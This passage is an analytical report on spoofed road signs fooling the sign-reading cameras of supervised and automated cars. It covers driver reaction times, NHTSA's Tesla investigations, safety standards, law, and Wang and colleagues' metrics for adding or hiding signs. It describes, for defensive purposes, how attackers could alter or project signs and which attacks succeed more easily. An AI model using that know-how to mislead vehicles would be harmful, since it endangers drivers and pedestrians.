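How long a driver has to correct the car depends on how the car responds to the false sign. Suppose a car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) adopts a target of 85 mph (38.0 m/s) and accelerates at a constant 1.5 m/s². This rate is assumed because McAfee's account does not give the Tesla's acceleration.

Time to reach 85 mph = (38.0 − 15.6) / 1.5 ≈ 15 seconds

Distance covered = (38.0² − 15.6²) / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 400 metres

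If the driver responds after 2.5 seconds, the car has sped up by about 8 mph, from 35 to 43 mph, and has travelled less than five metres further than it would have at a steady 35 mph. McAfee's driver braked at about 50 mph, which this car would reach after four and a half seconds.

An unneeded stop leaves the driver much less time. If the same car brakes hard for a phantom stop sign, at an assumed 6 m/s², it stops after 2.6 seconds and about 20 metres.

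| Driver responds after | Speed after a false 85 mph limit | Speed after a false stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 38 mph | 22 mph |
| 2.5 seconds | 43 mph | 1 mph |
| 5 seconds | 52 mph | Stopped |
| 10 seconds | 69 mph | Stopped |

A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react can prevent most of the acceleration but not the stop. They can only drive off again, and by then a vehicle behind may have hit them. If the car braked more gently, at 3 m/s², it would still be going 18 mph after 2.5 seconds, so the driver would have some chance of intervening before it stopped. How hard a car brakes depends partly on how late it detects the sign, and a phantom can appear at any distance.

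A gain of 8 mph can also be dangerous. At a braking rate of 7 m/s², a car needs about 17 metres to stop from 35 mph and about 27 metres from 43 mph, excluding the driver's reaction time. If a pedestrian steps out during those first seconds, the extra ten metres may matter more than the 85 mph that the car never reaches.

Smaller errors are harder for a supervising driver to catch than the misreading of 35 as 85. McAfee's webcam had read one altered sign as 45, and a car that made the same mistake would go from 35 to 45 mph in three seconds and then hold that speed. The driver would feel a short, moderate acceleration and see a plausible number. By the time they began to wonder, the car would be driving steadily at 10 mph too fast.

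### What US investigators found about supervision

Experiments usually measure takeover time from the moment the car alerts the driver to take over. A spoofed sign triggers no alert, so the driver also needs time to recognise the car's movement as a fault before responding. Takeover times measured after an alert are therefore a best case for spoofed signs.

Crashes provide evidence of how drivers behave without an alarm. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA analyzed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could establish how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The time was at least five seconds in 59 cases and more than ten in 19.

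Most of the drivers did not use the time they had. In 135 incidents with usable data, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. Even so, they had passed the checks that Tesla then used to monitor their engagement. A driver can therefore pass a car's engagement checks without following the road closely enough to supervise the car.

The 82 percent cannot be used to estimate u because crash records leave out the mistakes that drivers corrected in time. Suppose that 1,000 cars each make a dangerous mistake and drivers correct 950 of those mistakes in time. Investigators see only the crashes among the other 50, and in nearly all of those the driver reacted late or never. Crash records would look much the same whether drivers catch half of all mistakes or almost all. NHTSA did establish that many drivers failed when they had plenty of time, so extra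 seconds do not guarantee a correction.

Most of these crashes also differ from a spoofed speed limit because the Tesla failed to react to something ahead, and a driver who was looking away felt nothing unusual. If a spoofed sign makes the car accelerate, the driver is pushed into the seat, which may bring their attention back to the road. The failure rate may therefore be different.

In another 55 crashes, drivers appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, perhaps without realising it, while the cruise control kept running. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds after the override. A driver can therefore override one part of the automation and leave another active, so turning the wheel would not cancel a target speed that the cruise control had taken from a spoofed sign.

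NHTSA asked in 2022 whether Autopilot might undermine the driver's supervision, and by the end of its investigation it had little doubt that it did. Its closing summary found a weak system for keeping drivers engaged and a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency also called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems, so its findings do not describe every supervised car. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers. The crash analysis covers the period before the recall, so it cannot show how well the remedy worked.

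Later investigations concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which follows routes through city streets and obeys signs and lights. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), based on 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some complaints alleged that cars ran red lights, and others that they entered oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road despite the signs. These are reports and allegations, and none involves a known spoof.

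The inquiry is nevertheless relevant to spoofed signs, because their danger also depends on whether the driver has time to correct the car. NHTSA is examining whether unexpected actions by FSD "forestall the driver's supervision" by leaving too little time to respond. In at least some of the red-light cases, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction. A driver who has just watched the car stop correctly has good reason to relax right before it makes the mistake.

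In December 2025, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that its inquiry would assess how accurately FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it responds appropriately. In January 2026, Tesla got an extension to 23 February for part of its answer because it still had 8,313 records to review by hand. These records came from a keyword search and many were unrelated to the subject, so the number is not a count of violations.

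A separate investigation deals with glare, fog and dust. NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026 after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. It now covers more than 3 million Teslas, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) added that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they needed to intervene.

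Spoofed signs are likely to be worse than glare in this respect, because a good forgery leaves the picture sharp and the driver has to find the error unaided. Glare degrades the whole picture, so engineers can at least try to build software that detects it.

Crashes with supervised systems have continued. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described three more fatal crashes in the United States in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on, though this does not establish that either system caused them. Their article, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also questioned how much the public can learn from federal records that are so heavily redacted.

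### Is a poor supervisor a small loss?

If drivers supervise as badly as these investigations suggest, removing them might seem to reduce safety only slightly. This argument has some force against anyone who treats the driver as a complete defence against spoofed signs. A maker who assumes that u is close to zero is relying on attentiveness that many drivers of the investigated cars did not show.

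But a poor safeguard can still prevent many accidents. If drivers correct only half of the car's dangerous mistakes, removing the driver doubles the number that go uncorrected, and if they correct 95 percent, it multiplies that number by twenty. We cannot tell from crash records which figure is closer to the truth, because when a driver takes over in time, there is usually no crash to investigate.

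Drivers are probably also best at catching the most visible errors that spoofs cause. A driver who misses a stationary lorry while looking at a phone may still notice that the car is going much too fast in a 35 mph zone.

The argument is stronger if the driverless car has safeguards that the supervised car lacks. Mobileye said in 2020 that autonomous vehicles would use maps built from many cars' data in addition to sensing. If such additions catch more spoofed signs than a half-attentive driver did, losing that driver matters little. But this has to be shown for the particular car, and the driver's failings are not evidence of it.

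Overall safety figures cannot settle the question either. Tesla has repeatedly told the public that FSD is far safer than human driving. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading. Even flawless figures for FSD (Supervised) would describe the car and its driver together. They would leave out crashes that the system nearly caused but the driver prevented by braking or taking the wheel.

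## How safety standards and law count on the driver

Carmakers, too, treat the car and its driver as one system when they decide how carefully to engineer a component. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, allows lower requirements where a driver could prevent the harm. In a 2020 University of York blog post, *Controllability in a highly automated driving context*, the safety engineer Helen Monkhouse describes a driver who is in control and responsible as the basis of automotive safety practice. She lists situations that challenge this basis, including graffiti on road signs that affects a car's camera-based speed control.

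### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

Engineers start with a malfunction, such as a sign reader that outputs the wrong speed limit, and consider it in various driving situations. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes the three scales on which they rate each dangerous combination:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
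- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). It measures how often the car is in that driving situation, not how often the malfunction occurs.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). It reflects whether an average driver, in suitable condition and with ordinary training, can avoid the harm.

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the standard's definition of controllability class C2, under which at least 90 percent of drivers or other traffic participants can usually avoid harm. For C1 the figure is 99 percent, and C3 covers everything below 90 percent. In the formula for the probability of harm, u is the probability that nobody corrects the mistake in time, so C1 corresponds to a u of at most 0.01, C2 to at most 0.1 and C3 to anything higher. The match is approximate because a pedestrian who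 jumps aside avoids harm without correcting the car's mistake.

Engineers add the three ratings. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 give ASIL C, B and A. A sum of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, gives QM (quality management), which means ordinary good engineering is enough.

The level determines how much work goes into preventing the malfunction. For electronic hardware, Schildbach gives a target of at most 10 dangerous random failures per billion hours at ASIL D, and 100 at ASIL B and C. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have about 4 such failures a year at the stricter target and 40 at the looser one. Software doesn't fail at random, so the level instead governs how developers specify, write and test it.

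A change of one controllability class can therefore change the whole development effort. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), an industry critique, identifies controllability as the critical factor in the rating and says that engineers get little help in building evidence for the class they choose.

### The same false limit, rated three times

Suppose a car on a street with a 30 km/h limit reads the limit as 90. A pedestrian hit at a much higher speed may die, so severity is S3. Cars drive on town streets very often, so exposure is E4. These ratings are illustrative, and a real analysis would cover many more situations, but keeping severity and exposure fixed isolates the effect of the driver.

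| What the car does with the false limit | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows it on a display | S3 | E4 | C0 | Not used, because C is zero | QM |
| Adopts it in cruise control, with a driver supervising | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Adopts it with no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

The display gets C0 because the driver only has to carry on driving normally. This rating is generous, and it includes all of the advisory argument's assumptions about drivers. An assessor who expected one driver in a few hundred to follow the displayed number would choose C1, which would raise the level from QM to ASIL B.

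For the supervised car, C2 is plausible because braking is a familiar action and the car gains speed gradually. But C2 requires at least nine out of ten drivers to succeed, and we cannot tell from NHTSA's crash records whether they do. More optimistic or pessimistic assumptions about drivers could justify C1 or C3, so the level could be anything from ASIL B to ASIL D. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) likewise noted in *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for NHTSA, that some hazards can have different levels depending on the malfunction or the degree of automation.

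The scale also stops at C3 and ASIL D. The supervised car would already have those ratings if 15 percent of drivers failed to correct the cruise control. Removing the driver would then raise the share of uncorrected errors from 15 to 100 percent without changing the rating. Comparing integrity levels can therefore hide most of the protection lost by removing the driver.

### What people outside the car can do

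*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard as defining controllability by the driver's timely reactions. Electronic Design quotes broader wording for C2 that includes other traffic participants, so a driverless car is not uncontrollable by definition. If it stops for a phantom stop sign, the driver behind may well brake in time, and an assessor could reasonably argue for C2.

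A false high limit makes it harder for other people to protect themselves. Suppose a pedestrian starts to cross a six-metre street at 1.4 m/s when a car is 40 metres away and travelling at 30 km/h. The crossing takes 4.3 seconds and the car would arrive after 4.8, so the decision to cross is sound. If the car then adopts a limit of 90 km/h and accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it arrives after 3.6 seconds at nearly 50 km/h, with the pedestrian still about a metre from the far kerb. In practice the car should detect the pedestrian and brake, since the spoof affects only its reading of the sign, but the pedestrian's judgement no longer provides its normal protection.

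Shinde and colleagues propose to measure this kind of protection as Predictability, which they define as how well other road users can anticipate a car's behaviour before they must commit to a response. One of their examples of unexpected motion is abrupt acceleration. Researchers could then test the contribution of other road users, for instance by asking observers to forecast what a car will do. However, a high score in normal driving would be weak evidence of protection against spoofed signs, because the spoof makes the car behave in ways people do not expect.

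### Credit for a driver who has gone

*The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), Safe Autonomy's excerpt from a paper by Philip Koopman and co-authors Kane and Black, describes a risk of reusing components in driverless cars. In the original safety analysis, engineers may have given a component a lower integrity level because they assumed that drivers would cope with its malfunctions. Without a driver, the automation must handle those malfunctions, but its designers may not know about that assumption.

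Their examples are mostly mechanical. A driver presses harder on the brake pedal when power assistance fails, controls the car after a tyre bursts, and tries to counter acceleration that nobody commanded. They recommend that designers obtain or reverse-engineer the original assumptions, then show that the automation can do what the driver would have done. If the assumptions are unavailable, they recommend analysing the components for failures and treating defects reported in comparable production cars as credible.

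The same reasoning applies to a sign-reading camera. A supplier might develop it at QM for a dashboard display, where an occasional false 90 does no harm, and later sell it for a driverless car. The camera would be just as accurate, but there would be no driver to catch its mistakes.

Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, consider the problem for suppliers whose parts contribute nothing to the automation. Such a part fails in the same ways whether or not the car has a driver. But when no human can intervene, engineers must either assume the worst controllability class, which raises costs and makes parts harder to reuse, or depart from the standard. Shah and Ibarra want a new definition of controllability, but accept that it must not introduce new risks.

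Koopman and his co-authors make the stronger argument about risk, because the same failure can have worse consequences when nobody is there to respond. Shah and Ibarra have a point where the automation demonstrably responds as well as a driver would, since C3 then overstates the danger. Neither argument helps the maker of a sign reader much, because the sign reader's output directly determines how the automated car drives, and the automation can correct a false speed limit only if it can recognise that the limit is false.

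Others would extend controllability. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid developed a model for driving tasks that a human and a machine share, and applied it to three driver assistance systems. Shinde and colleagues, half of whom work at the self-driving lorry company Torc Robotics, propose Transferability for cars without drivers. It rates how reliably a car can switch to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition in time, using four classes from T0 (seamless transfer) to T3 (no usable fallback).

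They also distinguish what a car is designed to achieve from what it achieves in a given place. A car designed for T1 may achieve only T2 where the hard shoulder is blocked, in which case its maker has to qualify the claim, test further or restrict where the car drives. This is more informative than a blanket C3. But the sequence they measure begins when the car detects a fault, and a confidently misread sign produces no fault to detect. A car with an excellent fallback could still follow a forged 90 limit without using the fallback.

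### Which standard covers a taped sign?

The functional safety standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, meaning failures or behaviour that departs from the design intent. It would apply if a memory fault in the car changed a speed limit of 35 to 85. But if someone used tape to change the digit on the sign, the same false limit could reach the cruise control without any component failing.

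| Document | Main subject | How it applies to a taped sign |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Not directly, if the camera and software work as designed |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a function that works as designed but performs inadequately | Covers the camera's weakness with altered digits, but not an attacker's choices |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering over a vehicle's life | Applies if engineers treat the sign as a route for attacking the car |
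| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of a maker's cybersecurity management and its vehicles | Depends on whether the maker and the authority count the sign as a cyber threat |

ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), comes closest to addressing the technical weakness because it covers the limits of perception. Engineers look for conditions that trigger a wrong result, which can include mud or a strip of tape on a sign. But the standard leaves deliberate attacks on a car's vulnerabilities to cybersecurity standards, so a team could study altered digits thoroughly without considering who might alter them, or where.

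Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers describe possible attacks, estimate the damage and judge how feasible each attack is. They can judge feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. Taping a sign would rate as highly feasible on most of these criteria, since it takes minutes and requires no access to the car. Encryption and access control do little to prevent this attack because the camera has to accept light from any sign on the street.

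UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity. Its examples of threats include manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor. Tape on a sign similarly manipulates what a camera collects, but a carmaker could read the requirement as excluding signs because they are not part of the vehicle.

Schildbach (2018) considered security largely separate from functional safety and SOTIF, and thought engineers could therefore tackle it independently. This division makes work easier to organise, and EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research association, gives the three subjects separate chapters in its code of practice for automated driving. But the same weakness in a sign reader can be a performance limit on a muddy road and a security vulnerability once someone learns how to exploit it. If each team assumes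 that another has dealt with altered signs, there may be no team responsible for the weakness.

### Why failure rates do not describe an attacker

An average error rate describes accidental errors across a large fleet, but it can hide an attack on a single sign. Suppose the cameras in one car model dangerously misread one genuine sign in a million, and the fleet passes ten million signs a day. That makes ten dangerous misreadings a day, scattered across the country. Somebody then tapes a sign outside a school that 500 of these cars pass daily. If 58 percent of them misread it, the share McAfee measured with its single strip of tape, there will be 290 more dangerous misreadings a day, all in one place, but the fleet's overall rate will be only 30 in a million.

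Schildbach explains that ISO 26262 lets engineers split a strict requirement between redundant parts if the parts are sufficiently independent. Two independent components that each fail once in 10,000 uses fail together only once in 100 million. Two cameras may be independent when the cause is a broken wire or a faulty chip, but tape on a sign can mislead both at once.

An attacker can also invalidate the lower risk rating that ISO 26262 allows for low exposure. If a false speed limit were dangerous only on a rare type of road, engineers might rate the exposure at E2 instead of E4, which would lower the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability ratings by two points. That reduction is sensible for a malfunction that occurs at random, but an attacker can choose to spoof a sign on that type of road.

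The overall rate of sign vandalism can be estimated, as the county engineer did for the Tampa area. Manufacturers could use such figures to judge how often cars will meet damaged signs. But the figures would not account for someone who tries patterns of tape on a car of the same model until one works, then shares the result.

### Arguing the case instead

Shinde and colleagues describe UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, as a non-prescriptive framework of safety arguments backed by evidence. Koopman told the US Congress that he was the standard's primary author (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). Under UL 4600, the manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe in its intended use. Because the standard is meant for products that operate without human supervision, this argument cannot rely on the driver.

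For spoofed signs, a maker might claim that the car never adopts a speed limit that is unsafe for the road. The maker would need evidence about altered, projected and forged signs, and would have to argue that the tests covered what an attacker could plausibly do. UL 4600 also requires makers to keep checking their assumptions after the car is on sale. If researchers published a new spoof that worked, the maker would have to revisit the claim even if nobody had been hurt.

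ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It succeeds ISO/TR 4804, which Shinde and colleagues describe as covering both safety and cybersecurity by design. Considering the two together suits spoofed signs better than assigning them to separate teams. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers safety requirements for the machine-learned parts, the data for training and testing them, and the argument that their remaining errors are tolerable. A maker following it would have to explain, for example, whether the training images included altered signs, and what the sign reader does with an image unlike any it was trained on.

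None of the three documents sets a pass mark for spoofed signs. This makes them flexible, but a weak argument can look thorough if no independent reviewer challenges it. Koopman and Widen therefore propose several criteria for an acceptable automated car beyond its average risk, including that the computer not drive negligently and that the car conform to the industry's safety standards. A good crash record would not excuse a car that sped past a school because of tape on a sign, any more than it would excuse a human driver.

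### Who is responsible for the driving

A driver supervising cruise control remains responsible if it adopts a false speed limit and the car speeds. In his testimony, Koopman argued that poor driver monitoring and badly designed interfaces in cars that rely on driver supervision can lead to injuries and deaths. He wanted regulations for automated vehicles to cover partial automation too. Otherwise, a maker could leave more and more of the driving to the software while the driver kept all the responsibility.

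UN Regulation 157 has covered Level 3 automated lane keeping since 2021. It limits these systems to roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists, and it makes the active system responsible for the driving task, including compliance with traffic rules. The regulation sets conditions for approving the car, but national law still determines who pays for damage or faces prosecution. The Council of the European Union listed it among the many regulations that might be amended in June 2026.

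At the same meeting, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved broader rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations of their kind and reported that the systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and a global technical regulation for a group of countries that includes the United States.

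The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the contracting parties on 30 July that they had six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object.

The new rules rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs' page *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley on the draft global text, quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but notes that the text sets no quantitative performance limits. An authority would therefore have to judge for itself whether a maker has done enough about spoofed signs.

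The standard of a competent human driver helps with this judgement. A car that obeyed a sign projected onto a tree, or an infrared one, would fail that standard, but a maker could argue that its car need not do better than people do against a well-made forgery on a pole. In effect, the maker becomes responsible for the errors that a driver used to catch, but perhaps not for those that would also have deceived the driver.

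The rules may also give forgers a new kind of sign to imitate. Under a British proposal for the accompanying guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, cars would need strategies for responding to instructions from road safety agents, including instructions on written signs. Cars would have to obey these signs to avoid obstructing the police, but a car that obeys too readily would also follow anyone with a convincing fake.

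The United Kingdom has gone further in relieving the person in the car of responsibility for the driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally, where "autonomously" means that nobody is monitoring the road in order to intervene immediately. A company answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. Under the Act, the "user-in-charge", who could take control but is not doing so, generally commits no offence through the way the vehicle is driven.

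The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) notes that the user keeps other duties, such as insurance. A user who engages the system when the vehicle is obviously in a dangerous state also commits an offence. But a forged sign further along the road has no bearing on the state of the vehicle, and the user would not be to blame for missing it. These parts of the Act were still marked as prospective in May 2026, so they describe the planned division of responsibility.

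The United States has not committed to the UN rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the draft in January, including on possible conflicts with US safety standards. Countries that are party to the agreement are expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the text, but they can decline if they explain why. Meanwhile, US makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, NHTSA investigates defects and orders recalls, and the states largely decide who counts as the driver.

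Manufacturers also face claims for damages. Schildbach explains that manufacturers in the European Union are liable for harm from defective products even without fault, although some countries, such as Germany, excuse defects that manufacturers could not have avoided or recognised with the technology available at the time. In the United States, a manufacturer has a stronger case if its safety work matched the industry's best practice. After the published experiments on Teslas and Mobileye devices, a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a spoofed sign.

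### Interfering with signs as a crime

Whoever alters the sign may also be committing a crime. In England and Wales, section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* (1988) makes it an offence to intentionally interfere with traffic equipment, or cause anything to be on or over a road, without lawful authority or reasonable cause. The offence applies only if the danger of injury or serious damage would be obvious to a reasonable person. Traffic equipment includes lawfully placed signs, so taping over a digit or removing a stop sign could qualify.

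The law covers other spoofs less clearly. A forged sign may count as something placed on a road, but a sign projected onto a private building beside the road may not. A reasonable person who knew nothing about sign-reading cameras might also fail to see the danger of a small piece of tape. The law partly deals with this by considering what the accused actually knew. Someone who had tested the tape on the same car model could not easily plead ignorance, but an advertiser who innocently printed a stop sign on a poster probably could.

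Section 54 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. It applies when a person commits the existing offence and their conduct causes an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction that kills or seriously injures someone. Like the existing offence, the new offence does not extend to Scotland, and it was not yet in force in May 2026.

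A car would commit such an infraction if it exceeded the real speed limit because of a taped sign, or drove through a junction where someone had removed the stop sign. Stopping needlessly for a phantom might not be an infraction, even if a vehicle behind then crashed into the car. The new offence also depends on the kind of car the sign misleads. If the same taped sign led a human driver to kill somebody, prosecutors would have to use the existing offence, with its maximum of seven years, or a more general charge such as manslaughter.

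Elsewhere, laws against interfering with signs often predate automated cars. New York's law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1115*, concerns official traffic-control devices, so it suits a taped or stolen sign better than a forged one, which was never official. In Australia, the National Transport Commission's *How people will interact with an Automated Driving System* lists preventing third-party interference among the subjects of a planned safety law.

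Prosecutors would also need to prove what the car detected. Tape stays on a sign until somebody removes it, but a projection lasting half a second leaves nothing at the roadside, and in a driverless car there may be no witness. The draft global regulation provides for a data storage system for automated driving, according to Sidley. Unless that system keeps the relevant camera images, or at least a record of the sign the software detected, investigators may see only that the car suddenly sped up or stopped.

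## How a brief false detection becomes a lasting instruction

A car that reacted only to its latest camera picture would drive badly, because a lorry can block the view of a real stop sign for several seconds, and the sign leaves the camera's view before the car reaches the line. Cars therefore have to remember signs, and a false sign can enter the same memory as a real one. A sign projected for half a second, too briefly for most people to notice, can therefore still affect the car after the pictures show an ordinary street again.

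### Cars that remembered a sign for a minute

Wang and colleagues tested the memory of four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To keep the makers anonymous, they list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but not which four they used. With each car parked, they displayed a roadside sign ahead of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the spot where the sign had been.

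Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every run, even after 60 seconds. All three recognised speed limits, and they displayed the new limit only when they were about halfway past the empty spot. One of them also recognised stop signs, and its stop symbol stayed on until the car had passed the spot. The fourth car recognised stop signs but not speed limits, and it no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds.

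Spatial memorisation keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position, so a car waiting in a queue would keep a false stop sign in memory for as long as the queue lasted.

Delaying the display of a speed limit makes sense because a new limit begins at the sign, not 40 metres before it. But if someone briefly projected a false limit 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, the display would show it three seconds later, when the projection might already have gone. A speed limit also normally applies until another sign changes it, so a cruise control that adopted the false limit could follow it well beyond the place where it was projected.

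The shortest display in these tests was one second, so the tests don't show whether the cars would memorise a sign flashed for about half a second. That was long enough for the Tesla in the phantom experiments to detect a stop sign.

### Adding a sign takes one success, hiding one takes many

To hide a genuine sign from a car with this kind of memory, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could memorise the sign. To add a false sign, it has to work only once. Wang and colleagues express this in two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, with these symbols:

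- d is the distance at which the system normally begins to detect the sign.
- v is the car's speed.
- t is the shortest time in which the system can memorise a sign.
- m = d / (v × t) is the number of memory segments, the stretches of road that each give the car one chance to memorise the sign.
- n is the number of stretches into which the researchers divide d to measure the attack.
- fᵢ is the attack's success rate in measured stretch i, which is the share of pictures in which it works.

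If the segments are independent, the chance that an attack works in all of them is the product of its chances in each. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so its chance of success is one minus the product of the failure rates:

SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

The exponent m/n is needed because a measured stretch may contain several memory segments, or only part of one. If the success rate f is the same everywhere, the formulas simplify to f^m and 1 − (1 − f)^m.

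For example, take a detection distance of 30 metres, a speed of 30 mph (13.4 m/s), half a second to memorise a sign and a success rate of 20 percent in every segment:

m = 30 / (13.4 × 0.5) ≈ 4.5

SysAA = 1 − 0.8^4.5 ≈ 0.63

SysHA = 0.2^4.5 ≈ 0.0007

An attack that works 20 percent of the time in each segment has a 63 percent chance of adding a sign, but less than a 0.1 percent chance of hiding one. For a 50 percent chance overall, an attack would have to work about 86 percent of the time in each segment to hide a sign, but only about 14 percent of the time to add one.

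The result depends heavily on t, and the vehicle tests established only that one second is long enough. With the other values unchanged, the formulas give:

| Time to memorise a sign | Memory segments | Appearing attack succeeds | Hiding attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 22.4 | 99% | Practically never |
| 0.5 seconds | 4.5 | 63% | 0.07% |
| 1 second | 2.2 | 39% | 2.7% |

A shorter memorising time helps the car miss fewer genuine signs, but it also makes a false one easier to plant. Filtering out false detections gives limited protection because the filter has to work in every segment. If the memorising time is half a second, a filter that cuts the attack's success rate per segment from 20 to 10 percent lowers its overall chance of success only from 63 to 38 percent.

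### How far to trust the formulas

The formulas treat the segments as independent, which Wang and colleagues do not test. This is probably wrong, because the poster, light, camera and software stay the same throughout the approach. A pattern that works at 25 metres is more likely than average to work at 20 metres. If the attack worked either in every segment or in none, both measures in the example would be 20 percent. So if success in one segment makes success in the others more likely, the chance of adding a sign is between 20 and 63 percent, and the chance of hiding one is between 0.07 and 20 percent.

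Dependence between segments may change how much harder it is to hide a sign than to add one, but with equal success rates it cannot make hiding easier. An attack that works in every segment, as hiding requires, has also worked in at least one, which is enough to add a sign.

The formulas also use the share of pictures in which the attack succeeds as the chance that the car memorises a sign. Suppose a memory segment contains ten pictures and the car memorises a sign only if it detects it in at least six. If each picture has an independent 20 percent chance of producing a false detection, six or more will do so in only 0.6 percent of segments. The appearing attack would then succeed in about 3 percent of approaches instead of 63 percent. If false detections came in clusters, as they might when the sign is at a particular angle, the success rate would be higher. An outsider cannot calculate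 the true rate without knowing the car's rule for memorising signs.

The measures are still useful because average success rates can lead an engineer to try to prevent the wrong attack first. Wang and colleagues applied the measures to two attacks from the same 2019 paper, using the detector those attacks were designed for. On average, the hiding attack worked in 87.1 percent of pictures, about three times as often as the appearing attack. But with memory taken into account, the hiding attack scored only 45.1 percent and the appearing attack 87.6 percent.

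A sign with an altered digit is harder to analyse because the car may read it correctly in one segment and wrongly in the next. The car uses the reading from furthest away if it keeps its first one, but if later readings replace earlier ones, it uses the last, at least for speed limits. Carmakers would therefore need to test altered digits with the memory running, not only on single images.

### What happened when real cars met altered signs

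The team used the same four cars to test published hiding attacks, most of which failed. They designed the altered signs with three attack methods, using two different detectors for each method, which produced six stop signs and six 25 mph signs. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so the team had five functions to test with six signs each, or 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

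Only two of the 30 combinations worked, an overall success rate of 6.67 percent. Both succeeded in all three runs, and both involved the same car, which failed to show the stop sign.

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason why the attacks did so much worse than in the original papers. In support, they calculate an average SysHA of 12.6 percent for transferred hiding attacks, which is close to the result on the cars. But the individual cars do not fit this explanation well. One car kept a stop sign in memory for no more than 20 seconds, yet all six altered stop signs failed against it, so something other than long memory must have protected it. The car that missed the stop sign did have spatial memorisation, so the two successful patterns must have prevented it from memorising the sign at any point during the approach.

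The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. If a car can detect the sign from 30 metres and needs half a second to memorise it, it has about 27 chances to do so at 5 mph but only four or five at 30 mph. By the formula, an attack with a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each segment would succeed in 6 percent of approaches at 5 mph and 62 percent at 30 mph. The real difference is probably smaller, because neighbouring segments look almost identical at 5 mph, but the 6.67 percent figure still should not be applied to ordinary driving.

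Three runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works half the time, since such an attack would fail all three in one case out of eight. One or two of the 28 failed combinations might work that often, though it is very unlikely that many do.

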